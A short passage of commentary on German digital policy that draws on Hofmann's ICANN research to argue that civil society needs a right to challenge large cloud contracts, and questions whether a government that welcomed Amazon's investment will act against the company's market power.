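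Ehbauer and Kolain complain that civil society was barely represented at the Digital Summit. Hofmann's research on ICANN suggests that more invitations would not be enough, because participation in ICANN widened but the power to decide did not shift. Critics would gain more from a right to challenge large cloud contracts before the government signs them.

Beckedahl also wants the government to enforce existing laws against digital market power. The doubt Hofmann raised about the Commission in January 2025 applies here too, and Berlin now adds another reason for it, since a government that has just celebrated Amazon's investment may be slower to act against the company.
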